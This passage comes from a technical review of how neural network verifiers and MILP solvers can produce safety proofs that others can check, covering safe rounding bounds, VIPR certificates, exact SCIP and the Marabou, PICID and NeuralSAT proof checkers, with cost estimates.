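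Another benchmark, cersyve, concerns neural safety certificates, which are networks that mark out a set of safe states. Such a certificate must itself be verified. The verifier has to prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller keeps the system within the marked set. The accompanying software can use verification to guide training. If training runs until the verifier finds no more counterexamples, it will end too early when the verifier misses one.

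In aviation, Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. The properties include robustness to sensor changes of 5% to 40% and a requirement that the estimate move in the right direction when certain readings change. An airline could use these estimates to decide when to service a part, and the company also envisages showing them to pilots in flight. Aviation products need approval from certification authorities, and the company describes checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. It cites a 2023 report on formal methods that it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

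None of these three benchmark descriptions mentions an independent check of a safety verdict. The competition re-runs the counterexamples that tools submit for these problems but has no corresponding test for "unsat" answers. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for them as a longer-term goal.

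## Can a MILP solver prove its own verdict?

Commercial solvers provide no proof of their MILP results, but the open-source solver SCIP can now write one that a separate program can check. Such proofs take a lot of computation. A verifier with access to the linear programs can instead correct each dual bound for rounding itself, which takes much less.

### Safe bounds from inexact multipliers

Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published this correction in 2004. It uses the multipliers that a floating-point solver returns for a linear program to compute a bound that holds even if the multipliers are slightly wrong.

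Suppose the task is to minimise c·v subject to Av ≥ b, and each variable v_j also has finite limits l_j and u_j. Take any list λ of non-negative multipliers, one per constraint, and let r = c - Aᵀλ. Every feasible v then satisfies

c·v = λ·(Av) + r·v ≥ λ·b + Σ_j min(r_j·l_j, r_j·u_j)

The equality only regroups terms. Because Av ≥ b and no multiplier is negative, λ·(Av) is at least λ·b. Each product r_j·v_j is smallest at one end of the range of v_j, and the sum adds up these smallest values.

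With exact optimal multipliers, the right-hand side equals the optimum of the linear program. A floating-point solver usually returns only approximations of them, but the bound is valid for any nonnegative λ, so errors in λ can weaken it but cannot make it invalid. If rounding has made a multiplier slightly negative, the verifier replaces it with 0.

The leaf a1 = 1 of the running example shows the effect. Finding the largest y there means minimising -y = h2 - h1 under two constraints:

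- x - h1 ≥ 0
- h2 - x ≥ -1/2

The correct multipliers are 1 and 1, which give y ≤ 1/2. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 0.999 instead. The terms of the sum are then:

| Variable | r_j | Range | Smallest value of r_j·v_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | -0.001 | -1 to 1 | -0.001 |
| h1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.001 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 |

The first part of the bound, λ·b, is -0.4995. Using this term alone would give y ≤ 0.4995, which is false because y = 1/2 at x = 1/2. Adding the -0.001 from the table gives y ≤ 0.5005. This bound is valid, though slightly looser than the true maximum, and it still closes the leaf for t = 0.6.

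The computer evaluates the formula in floating-point arithmetic too, and ordinary rounding could push the result past the true bound. Under IEEE-754, a program can round every operation down or up. It computes each r_j once in each direction, multiplies both values by both limits, keeps the smallest product and sums the terms, rounding down. The result is never greater than the exact value of the formula.

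Where directed rounding is too slow or unavailable, a program can round normally and then subtract a bound on the rounding error. *A Compact Weight-Space Integer Programming Formulation for Balanced Minimum Evolution* (2026) describes a solver for evolutionary trees that does this. In double precision, a sum of k terms, added in any order, is off by at most γ_k times the sum of their absolute values, where γ_k = kδ/(1 - kδ) and δ = 2^-53. The solver's optimality claims were all correct on cases small enough to check by enumeration.

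This allowance would also have prevented the earlier error in the network with two constants of 2^53. In that network, k is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 2^54, so the allowance is about 6. Adding it raises the computed upper bound from 0 to about 6, which is loose but valid, and the case remains undecided.

Computing a safe bound takes about as much arithmetic as checking one solution against all the constraints, which is normally far less than solving the linear program. The formula needs finite limits on the variables, which network encodings have because every input and neuron is bounded. Verifiers that run their own search and call a solver only for linear programs, such as n2v and nnenum, could apply the formula at every leaf and to every neuron bound they get from a linear program. A verifier that passes the whole MILP to Gurobi cannot, because Gurobi does not export the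 leaves.

The formula does not protect against errors in its inputs. If a neuron bound or a cutting plane is invalid, the resulting bound may be invalid too. A user still has to trust that the verifier applied the correction and covered every case.

### A certificate for the whole tree

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016), by Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy, introduced VIPR, a file format that records the reasoning of an entire branch-and-bound run. Its simple structure lets researchers write their own checkers without expert knowledge of MILP algorithms.

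A VIPR file states the problem in exact fractions and the claim to be proved, which is either infeasibility or a range for the optimum. A numbered list of derived constraints follows. Each line names the rule that produced it and the earlier lines it uses:

- **Assumption:** The file may introduce any constraint, but everything derived from it depends on that assumption.
- **Linear combination:** Multiply earlier constraints by numbers with suitable signs and add them.
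- **Rounding:** If the left-hand side contains only whole-number variables with whole-number coefficients, round the right-hand side to a whole number.
- **Closing a split:** If a conclusion follows both from "s ≤ k" and from "s ≥ k + 1", where k is a whole number and s is a sum that can only take whole values, drop both assumptions.

Another rule uses the objective value of a known solution as a bound. The last line of an infeasibility proof must be a contradiction that depends on no assumption.

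For the running example with t = 3/5, replacing y with h1 - h2 gives the following certificate, which omits the problem constraints that the proof does not need.

| Line | Constraint | Origin | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 - a1 ≤ 0 | Problem | – |
| 2 | h1 - x + a1 ≤ 1 | Problem | – |
| 3 | h2 ≥ 0 | Problem | – |
| 4 | h2 - x ≥ -1/2 | Problem | – |
| 5 | h1 - h2 ≥ 3/5 | Problem | – |
| 6 | a1 ≤ 0 | Assumption | 6 |
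| 7 | a1 ≥ 1 | Assumption | 7 |
| 8 | 0 ≥ 3/5 | (5) + (3) - (1) - (6) | 6 |
| 9 | 0 ≥ 1/10 | (5) + (4) - (2) + (7) | 7 |
| 10 | 0 ≥ 1/10 | Closes the split between 6 and 7, using 8 and 9 | – |

Lines 8 and 9 are the Farkas refutations of the two leaves, and line 10 joins them. If the file covered only the leaf a1 = 0, its last line would still depend on line 6, so a correct checker would reject the file.

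The rounding rule allows a shorter proof that doesn't split the problem. Adding lines 5 and 3 and subtracting line 1 gives a1 ≥ 3/5. Since a1 is a whole number, a1 ≥ 1. Adding this to lines 5 and 4 and subtracting line 2 gives 0 ≥ 1/10 again.

Most cutting planes for networks involve continuous variables such as h1, so the rounding rule does not cover them. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) explains that SCIP proves its mixed-integer cuts with the split rule instead.

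*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) considers a MILP solver too large and complex to prove correct, so each result is certified instead. But a certificate proves the result only for the problem written in its own file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that an implementation error can make that problem differ from the intended one. For a neural network, a wrong neuron bound would have this effect.

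### Who checks the certificate

Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, showed that the original VIPR checker, a C++ program called viprchk, can accept a false proof. Their example maximises x1 + x2, where both variables are 0 or 1, so the true maximum is 2. They forged a certificate giving the maximum as 1. It listed the solution (0, 1) and used the rule for known solutions to conclude that x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The checker accepted this, even though a known solution to a maximisation problem shows only that the maximum is at least as large as that solution's value.

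A safety verdict obtained by maximising y is also an upper bound on a maximum. A certificate is supposed to remove the need to trust the solver, so the checker has to reject forged files, even though Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to produce one.

In another example from Wood and colleagues, viprchk rejected a valid proof. VIPR files record when each line is last used so that the checker can delete it from memory. After they changed one of these entries, viprchk deleted a line too early and could not confirm a correct derivation.

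Wood and colleagues therefore defined the rules precisely and translated each certificate into one large logical formula that is true exactly when the certificate is valid. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas involving arithmetic, then evaluates the formula, without searching because it contains no unknowns. They used Why3, a system for machine-checked proofs, to prove that the formula is equivalent to the certificate's validity, with about 130 lemmas. The proof does not cover their C++ program of about 4,500 lines, which reads the certificate file and writes the formula.

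They tested both checkers on the 106 certificates from the original VIPR experiments, and their new checker confirmed that all were valid. On the 56 numerically easy problems, the new checker averaged about 104 seconds and viprchk about 42. On the 50 hard ones, the new checker averaged about 83 seconds and viprchk about 19. The new checker was slower even though it spread the work over several machines.

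Hojny and colleagues also point to a checker built with CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. The checker's developers verified it using the proof assistant HOL4.

### Exact arithmetic in SCIP

A solver that works in exact arithmetic has no feasibility tolerance, so it has no grey zone. In the running example, it must report "infeasible" at t = 1/2 + 10^-9, where the earlier false alarm occurred.

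SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, is the first regular version of SCIP with an exact mode for MILP problems. Solving every linear program in fractions would be too slow, so this mode normally solves them in floating-point arithmetic and then makes the bounds safe against rounding errors. One method for doing this, bound shift, is the formula of Neumaier and Shcherbina. Another, project and shift, adjusts the multipliers instead.

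SCIP calls an exact LP solver when these methods fail and in several other situations, such as when all integer variables are fixed or when the bound is close to the value that would close the case. The second condition matters for t = 1/2 + 10^-9. If the second multiplier in the leaf a1 = 1 is too small by 10^-8, the safe bound is 1/2 + 5·10^-9, which is valid but slightly above t, so only a more exact calculation can close the leaf.

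The exact mode offers only some of SCIP's usual techniques, and the certificate leaves out presolve:

| Step | In exact mode | In the VIPR certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Presolve | Yes, in fractions | No |
| Bounds from linear programs | Yes, safe or exact | Yes |
| Branching | Yes, with one main branching rule | Yes |
| Gomory mixed-integer cuts | Yes, with directed rounding | Yes |
| Other built-in cuts | No | – |
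| Constraint propagation | Yes, with directed rounding | Yes |
| Learning constraints from closed cases | Yes, with directed rounding | Yes |

Constraint propagation tightens the bounds on variables one constraint at a time. In *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024) added this step and constraint learning to exact SCIP, and performance on a standard benchmark improved by 23%.

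The separate method of Hoen and colleagues can fill the gap that presolve leaves in the proof, but only for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose data are all integers. Network encodings contain continuous variables and fractional weights, so a complete proof requires switching presolve off.

Hojny and colleagues measured the cost of exact solving on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of MILP problems, with a limit of two hours and three random seeds per problem. The figures come from Leon Eifler's dissertation, *Algorithms and Certificates for Exact Mixed Integer Programming*, and cover the 350 runs that at least one setting completed:

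| Setting | Runs solved | Average time | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s | 21,109 |
| Floating-point, with only the features of exact mode | 235 | 1,059 s | 14,185 |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s | 2,182 |

On these runs, exact solving took 10.8 times as long as the default. Much of that gap comes from features that exact solving lacks, since floating-point SCIP with the same restrictions was about four times slower than the default. On the 153 runs that all three settings completed, exact solving took 6.8 times as long as the default. Hojny and colleagues caution that the slowdown on an individual problem can be far larger or smaller.

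Certificates require extra time and storage. Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, used exact SCIP 10.0.3 to prove a case of Chvátal's conjecture, a statement about families of sets, for sets drawn from eight elements. According to earlier work that they cite, a single certificate for this case would exceed one terabyte, too much for viprchk. They divided the problem into 38 parts and obtained 38 certificates totaling 14 gigabytes. Writing the certificates increased the total solving time from about 5.1 to 11.5 hours, and viprchk took 1,970 seconds of processor time to check them all.

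Dividing the problem reduced the work as well as the file sizes. Without certificates, exact SCIP took about 72 hours on the undivided problem, while the fastest divided run finished in under two hours on 52 cores. Looney and colleagues had also found that switching off Gomory cuts and conflict analysis made exact SCIP much faster on these problems.

Besides the 38 certificates, their proof requires a mathematical argument that symmetrical cases need no separate treatment, and a check that the parts cover the whole problem. A network verifier that splits on neurons could divide its work the same way. Its splits would be simpler to justify, because each neuron is either on or off and VIPR has a rule for closing such a split.

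Users of an exact solver must still trust its code if it produces no certificate. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) used MILP solvers inside a larger algorithm that logged proofs for another checker, VeriPB. The proofs exposed four wrong results from exact SCIP. Rounding should not affect an exact solver, so a programming error is a more likely explanation. Gurobi wrongly claimed optimality nine times, on four problems. A claim of optimality includes a dual bound, so a commercial solver can return wrong dual bounds even on problems not designed to mislead it.

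Such failures seem to be rare. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) used exact arithmetic to recheck every solution that floating-point SCIP accepted and every case it closed. In the vast majority of runs, all of these decisions were correct.

### What a proof would cost for a network

None of these papers reports running exact SCIP or a VIPR checker on a neural network, so the costs can only be estimated.

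The ACAS Xu aircraft networks are a favourable case because they are small. Each has 5 inputs and 300 neurons, so the MILP needs about 605 variables, with one for each input and two for each neuron (its value and a binary variable). Writing each of the roughly 13,000 weights as an exact fraction takes about 20 characters, so the problem statement is well under a megabyte.

The leaves take much more space. A leaf needs at most about 600 multipliers, but each can have thousands of digits if the solver computes it exactly. This is because exact solutions of linear equations are ratios of determinants, which can be that long for several hundred equations with 24-bit weights. One leaf could then take several megabytes. Isac and colleagues recorded an average of 13,000 leaves per safety verdict with Marabou, and a verdict with that many leaves of this size would need tens of gigabytes.

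Safe bounds reduce the file size considerably. The file can store the solver's floating-point multipliers, which are short fractions, together with the remainders r_j as multipliers for the variables' limits. At roughly 50 kilobytes per leaf, a verdict would need less than a gigabyte, and all 113 safety verdicts would need about 70 gigabytes. These estimates assume that a MILP solver would need as many leaves as Marabou, and leave out the proofs of the neuron bounds. A newer version of the format, VIPR 1.1, accepts steps derived in floating-point arithmetic, and a program converts them to the original format before the check.

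Dense weights also make each step slower. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's constraints contain a coefficient for every neuron in the previous layer, whereas many ordinary MILP problems have short constraints with small whole numbers. Exact calculations on long rows of 24-bit fractions quickly produce fractions with more bits. The slowdown on networks could therefore be well above the average factor of about 10 on MIPLIB.

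Even the average tenfold slowdown, doubled again for writing certificates, would extend MIPVerify's ten-hour run on the small digit classifier to about eight days on the same machine. This is probably an underestimate, because Gurobi is generally faster than SCIP even when both use floating-point arithmetic. The largest network in the 2025 competition has 138 million parameters. Its weights alone would fill almost three gigabytes, and a MILP would have to repeat the convolutional weights at every position in the image.

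The verifier also has to write every weight to the problem file exactly, either as a fraction or with all of its decimal digits. SCIP's exact mode reads a coefficient of 0.1 as exactly 1/10, but a network that stores 0.1 in single precision uses a nearby fraction. If the verifier writes rounded decimals, SCIP will prove a statement about a slightly different network.

Gokavarapu proposes a certificate system for ReLU networks in which each neuron bound, cut and closed case comes with its own exact multipliers. To keep the files compact, the system rescales every constraint to whole numbers with no common factor. The paper's listed contributions include small worked examples but no timings on benchmark networks.

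## Can network verifiers deliver proofs that others can check?

Several network verifiers can produce proofs that others can check, but so far only for small networks. Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to do this in 2022, and to their knowledge it was the first. Marabou solves its linear programs with its own simplex code instead of a commercial solver, so it has access to every leaf of its search tree and can record why each one closed.

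### How Marabou builds a proof

Marabou writes a verification problem as equations with 0 on the right-hand side, plus a lower and an upper bound for every variable. In the running example, let z1 and z2 be the sums that enter the two neurons, and let k be a constant whose bounds are both 1/2. Let d2 be the second neuron's output minus its input sum, which is never negative. The equations are then:

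- E1: x - z1 = 0
- E2: x - k - z2 = 0
- E3: h1 - h2 - y = 0
- E4: z2 + d2 - h2 = 0

For t = 3/5, the search for a counterexample adds the bound y ≥ 3/5. Suppose Marabou splits on the first neuron. The "off" case adds the bounds z1 ≤ 0 and h1 ≤ 0. The "on" case adds z1 ≥ 0 and a fifth equation, E5: z1 - h1 = 0.

Both cases are leaves, and Marabou stores a Farkas vector for each, with one multiplier per equation. Adding the multiplied equations gives another equation with 0 on the right. If the largest value of its left-hand side within the bounds is negative, the case has no solution.

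| Leaf | Combination | Result | Largest left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | E3 | h1 - h2 - y = 0 | 0 - 0 - 3/5 = -3/5 |
| First neuron on | E1 - E2 + E3 - E4 + E5 | k - d2 - y = 0 | 1/2 - 0 - 3/5 = -1/10 |

The margins of 3/5 and 1/10 are the same as in the earlier refutations of these leaves. The vectors need no entries for the bounds, because the signs in the resulting equation show which bounds to use.

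Marabou produces Farkas vectors with little extra computation. The simplex algorithm adds multiples of equations to other equations, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones. Marabou stores the coefficients of that combination and updates them at each step. When a derived equation contradicts the bounds, the coefficients that produced it form the Farkas vector.

Bounds that follow from the shape of the ReLU have no such vector, so Marabou records them as lemmas. In the example, E2 gives z2 ≤ 1 - 1/2 = 1/2, and the shape of the ReLU then gives h2 ≤ 1/2. The lemma contains the bound on z2, the vector that proves it, the rule that leads from z2 to h2, and the new bound. From then on, h2 ≤ 1/2 counts as given in this case and every case split off from it. Marabou uses eight such rules, which *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin,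 Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists. By another of these rules, a neuron is on if its output has a positive lower bound.

### What the checker does

The checker goes through the tree from the top, following each branch to its end, and accepts the proof only if every step passes:

1. **Root:** It compares the equations, bounds and ReLUs stored at the top of the tree with the problem that the proof is supposed to settle. Without this step, a valid proof about one network could pass as a proof about another.
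2. **Split:** It confirms that the two branches are the on and off cases of a single ReLU in the problem. It then adds the new bounds and equations to its own list for each branch.
3. **Lemma:** It uses the vector to confirm the first bound, and checks that one of the permitted rules leads from there to the second. If so, it adds the second bound to its list.
4. **Leaf:** It adds up the multiplied equations and tests whether the largest possible left-hand side is negative.

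For the running example, this means one split and the two sums in the table. The checker does not search, and it never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

Because the proof does not cover Marabou's preprocessing, the checker would take a bound that preprocessing had tightened too far as given.

### Results on the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 problems, testing four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it returned 113 safety verdicts. On average, producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7%, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the problem.

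The real overhead is probably higher than 5.7%. Isac and colleagues had not yet adapted all of Marabou's many bound-tightening routines to produce proofs, so they switched the others off for the experiments. A normal run would use those routines to shorten the search.

Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, or about one in 19,000. A proof is complete only if all its leaves pass, and the 77 failures were spread over 16 of the 113 verdicts, so about one proof in seven was incomplete. Most of these had only a few failed leaves. One had many, which the authors suspect came from numerical trouble in the problem itself, such as very small coefficients.

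A verdict may still be correct when a leaf fails, because the case may have no solution even if the stored vector fails to prove it. cvc5, an SMT solver that does not rely on rounded arithmetic, found that none of the 77 cases had a solution, taking less than 20 seconds for each. All 113 verdicts therefore stood. For 16 of them, however, a user has to trust cvc5 as well as the checker, unless cvc5 writes a proof of its result that can replace the faulty vector.

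### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's developers wrote its own checker in C++ as part of the tool. The checker computes in floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it can repeat the errors it is supposed to catch.

The earlier network with two constants of 2^53 shows how. Its output equation is g1 + h - g2 - y = 0, and the search for a counterexample adds the constraint y ≥ 1/2. The largest possible left-hand side is 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 - 1/2 = 1/2, so an exact checker rejects the leaf. A double-precision checker that adds from left to right rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, gets -1/2 and accepts the leaf.

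Desmartin and colleagues therefore rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in theorem prover. The theorems describe the program that runs, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the proven model. However, in 2023 they reported that a first version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, although it checked each proof they tried in under 40 minutes.

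The 2024 version, called Imarabou, did worse on a different test. Desmartin and colleagues used 90 safety verdicts about a network that steers a small robot. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof, while Imarabou took about 106 seconds, some 2,000 times as long. Imarabou also took more than a hundred times as long to check a verdict as Marabou took to find it, which was about 0.92 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures chosen because they make theorems easier to prove. The 2023 version, for example, stored vectors as plain lists, although a format that skips zeros ran faster.

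The theorems do not yet cover the whole program. Imandra has proved that a leaf's linear program has no solution if the leaf passes the check, that the on and off cases of a ReLU together cover everything, and that each of the eight rules is correct. A theorem combining these results would show that a problem has no solution whenever Imarabou accepts its proof tree, but in 2024 this was left for future work. Until someone proves it, a bug in the code that walks through the tree could let a bad proof pass.

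Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) write in *PICID* that they know of no other formally verified checker for proofs about neural networks. They also note that this checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers rely on. A verifier must run without those optimisations for its proofs to be checked this way, which limits it to small networks.

One could also verify the verifier itself, so that individual verdicts need no proof. The PICID paper mentions one such program, the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, which was written and verified in the Rocq proof assistant. It handles networks of only a few neurons.

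### Proofs in a standard format

PICID is a verifier built on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An existing program, Carcara, then checks them using exact arithmetic. Carcara is much smaller than PICID, although nobody has formally verified it. Because the format is standard, users can choose a different checker, and some software already translates Alethe proofs for the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant.

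PICID divides the work between two programs. CaDiCaL, a solver for logical formulas, tries setting neurons on or off, and Marabou tests whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. Each program produces a proof of its own part, and PICID combines the proofs into one file.

The proofs also speed up the search. When Marabou refutes a case, PICID finds which on/off decisions the refutation used. In the running example, the refutation of the case where the first neuron is off uses h1 ≤ 0 but not the second neuron's state, so the first neuron must be on in any counterexample. If PICID had split on the second neuron first, it would have needed to refute this case only once instead of once in each branch.

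The same analysis makes the proofs shorter. Marabou learns many lemmas that no refutation uses. Starting from each leaf, PICID lists the lemmas whose bounds appear in the refutation, removes as many as it can while the contradiction still holds, and repeats this for the proofs of the remaining lemmas. The file includes only the lemmas that PICID keeps. Lemmas are numbered in the order Marabou learned them, and each lemma's proof may use only earlier ones, which prevents circular arguments. The procedure comes from the proof minimisation paper mentioned earlier, by Isac, Refaeli and others.

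The table shows what became of PICID's safety verdicts when it ran on 16 processor cores.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Safety verdicts | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| cersyve (controllers) | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
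| MNIST (digits) | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 598 | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

Marabou tests a Farkas vector before writing it to the proof file. If the test fails, Marabou leaves a hole, a step marked as unproven, for another solver to prove.

The paper reports that more than 99% of proofs were valid. This figure counts only the proofs whose check finished, of which 527 out of 532 were valid. Only 88% of all safety verdicts have a valid proof. The largest group without one is the 54 verdicts that PICID reached during preprocessing, which proof production still does not cover.

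PICID cannot yet handle a property with several alternatives, so the digit-classifier experiments split each robustness problem into nine parts, one for each wrong label. Each valid proof in that row rules out one wrong label for one image, and proving the image robust requires all nine proofs.

PICID returned a false "unsat" verdict on one cersyve problem, for which Marabou had found a counterexample. The accompanying proof had holes, so a user who insisted on a complete proof would have rejected the verdict, and the holes show which cases could contain the error. Carcara also rejected two proofs on the same benchmark as invalid, though PICID had not flagged them. Those two verdicts may still be correct, but no other setting of Marabou or PICID without parallel search confirms them with a proof that a checker accepts.

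Writing Alethe proofs made Marabou between 1.18 and 1.6 times slower on safety verdicts, depending on the benchmark. Most of the slowdown comes from writing the files and converting the vectors in exact arithmetic. PICID's improved search more than makes up for the slowdown, and on a single core PICID reached safety verdicts 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on average.

Parallel search reaches more verdicts but makes checking harder. On the ACAS Xu networks, PICID with 16 cores needed about 618 seconds per safety verdict, and Carcara needed about 1,014 seconds on one core to check a proof. The parallel workers do not share what they learn, so they may prove similar lemmas repeatedly.

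### Proofs that leave work to the checker

NeuralSAT also decides on/off cases with logical search, but computes bounds with faster methods than Marabou's. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the tool, predicted that the tool's search could supply proofs "with minimal overhead", because it already records how each conflict follows from earlier decisions. This record shows that the refuted cases cover every possibility, but not why each case is impossible, which takes arithmetic to show.

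NeuralSAT's developers presented their proof system at NeurIPS in 2025. According to the PICID paper, the proofs are compact and omit many details, which the checker fills in by repeatedly calling a MILP solver. This solver uses floating-point arithmetic. The check can expose a mistake in NeuralSAT's own bounds, unless the solver makes the same mistake, but it relies on a series of "infeasible" status codes that nobody can verify. An exact solver such as SCIP could in principle handle these calls and write a certificate for each, with the overhead described in the previous section.

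On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using only ordinary processors:

| | PICID, one core | PICID, 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 180 | 137 | 155 | 180 |
| Safety verdicts | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Average time per safety verdict | 631 s | 618 s | 76 s |
| Safety verdicts with a valid proof | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Average time to check a proof | 503 s | 1,014 s | 2,816 s |

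NeuralSAT solved every problem and was about eight times faster, but its checker could confirm proofs for fewer than half of its safety verdicts. For 22 others the check ran out of time or memory, and 55 had no proof. The averages cover different problems because each tool solved a different set. On the problems that all the tools solved, NeuralSAT took about 49 seconds to reach a verdict and 731 seconds to check it, while PICID on one core took about 226 seconds to reach a verdict and 114 seconds to check it.

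The developers of one of the two tools made the comparison. They could produce NeuralSAT proofs only for this benchmark and attributed this to technical limitations, so NeuralSAT's own team might get better results.

### Proofs by way of a simpler network

A verifier can sometimes avoid a long proof about a large network by proving something about a simpler one. In the running example, dropping the second neuron gives a network with output y' = h1. Since h2 is never negative, y' is at least y for every input, so if y' is at most t, y is too.

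A checkable proof of this kind must show that the simpler network's output is never below the original's and that the simpler network satisfies the property. An existing proof-producing verifier could supply the second part. The first part needs its own rules, because Marabou's proof trees have no step for comparing two networks.

For t = 1.2, the simpler network is enough to prove the property, because y' never exceeds 1. For t = 0.6, it is too coarse, and the verifier has to restore the second neuron. The saving therefore depends on how much of a network the verifier can remove while the property still holds for the rest.

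Gokavarapu's certificates, described in the previous section, would cover more steps than Marabou's proofs do, but so far they are mainly a design.

### What stops the fastest verifiers?

None of the systems described so far covers the methods that make α,β-CROWN and similar tools fast. PICID's developers write that it does not scale as well as the leading verifiers because it omits these methods, which they call "intrinsically complex to prove".

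α,β-CROWN bounds each undecided ReLU by straight lines, and a separate program could recompute the resulting bounds from the slopes and the splits. However, the proof can be large because the tool uses bounds for every hidden neuron as well as for the output, and optimises them together. The larger of the two digit classifiers in the PICID tests has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. If the upper and lower bound of each neuron use their own slopes for all the neurons in earlier layers, a proof has to list about 790,000 numbers, which take up roughly 3 megabytes in single precision. If the verifier recomputed these bounds in every case of the search, each leaf could add as much as another 3 megabytes.

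For larger networks, the checker's running time is the bigger problem. In the 2025 competition's network with 138 million parameters, pushing one bound through all the layers takes roughly 15 billion multiplications. At ten million exact multiplications per second, an optimistic guess for long fractions, this takes 25 minutes, and the network has millions of neurons whose bounds need justifying. A checker could save a lot of time by rounding every operation in the safe direction instead of computing exactly, and by using plain intervals wherever they are tight enough.

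Rounding can also leave a proof incomplete. Suppose α,β-CROWN, working in single precision, closes a case because the computed bound is just below the threshold, while the exact bound from the same slopes is just above it. The case may well contain no counterexample, but these slopes do not prove it. To avoid this, the verifier would have to require a safety margin before closing a case, which means more splitting.

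A checker would also need rules for everything else these tools do. Ladner and colleagues list cutting planes, several branching methods, and support for functions such as tanh, sigmoid and the trigonometric functions. PICID's proofs cover only ReLU networks. Its developers say that extending them to other piecewise linear functions should be straightforward, but a smooth function can't be split into a finite set of linear cases. Each straight line used to bound the curve needs a proof that it stays above or below it, and the values involved are usually irrational.

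The developers also have little incentive to solve these problems, because the competition awards 10 points for a correct safety verdict with or without a proof.

The gap in network size is correspondingly wide:

| System | Who or what confirms a safety verdict | Largest network reported in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq-NN-Roll | The verifier itself is formally verified | A few neurons |
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | Exact checker with a formally verified core | 300 neurons |
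| PICID with Carcara | Exact checker, not formally verified | 1,024 neurons |
| NeuralSAT with its own checker | Floating-point MILP solver | 300 neurons, in the PICID tests |
| α,β-CROWN | Nothing | 138 million parameters |

The largest competition network is roughly 350 times as big as PICID's largest, which has about 400,000 weights. α,β-CROWN's team entered it in every benchmark of the 2026 competition, though the tool did not necessarily settle every problem in them. In the MNIST digit benchmark, PICID's developers did not attempt even the largest of the three classifiers, which has six hidden layers instead of four.

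## What would an exactly checked safety verdict still leave unproved?

Suppose a verifier declares the running example safe for t = 3/5 and produces the ten-line certificate shown earlier, and an exact checker accepts it. If the checker's code is correct, no assignment of the variables with a1 equal to 0 or 1 satisfies all the constraints in that file. The solver's tolerances and rounding errors no longer matter.

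The user, however, wants to know whether a program on a particular machine can output more than 3/5 for an allowed input. The certificate rules this out only if the constraints describe the network in the file and the machine computes the mathematical function that network defines.

### From the network file to the constraints

A conversion program turns the layers, weights, input set and property into constraints. If it makes a mistake, the result is a valid certificate for the wrong problem. Wrong neuron bounds and rounded weights, discussed earlier, are two such mistakes, and the program can also encode the property incorrectly. To prove "y is at most 2/5", the verifier has to add y ≥ 2/5. If a sign error turned this into y ≤ -2/5, the constraints would have no solution, because y is never negative. An exact checker would correctly accept the proof, although the property fails at x = 1/2.

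Exact replay can help find these mistakes. Running the network on an allowed input gives every variable a value, and these values must satisfy every constraint except the one that negates the property. In the earlier example where an error set the first neuron's upper bound to 0.3, any x above 0.3 breaks the constraint h1 ≤ 0.3·a1. A random input between -1 and 1 has a 35% chance of exposing the error. To test the property's constraint, one can choose a threshold for which a counterexample is known and check that the counterexample satisfies all the constraints. An error that excludes only a small region of inputs could still go unnoticed.

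A second, independently written converter gives better protection, because the two sets of constraints can be compared line by line. For a fully connected ReLU network, the converter can be short, since each neuron needs only one equation and four inequalities. Other layers have more complicated conventions. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA came from misreading one of them, the distance the window moves.

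### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output of the network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the deployed network. The deployed network's output depends on the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of additions. If the order can vary between runs, the property has to hold for every output that can occur. Exact arithmetic does not make a verifier practically sound unless the deployed network also computes exactly.

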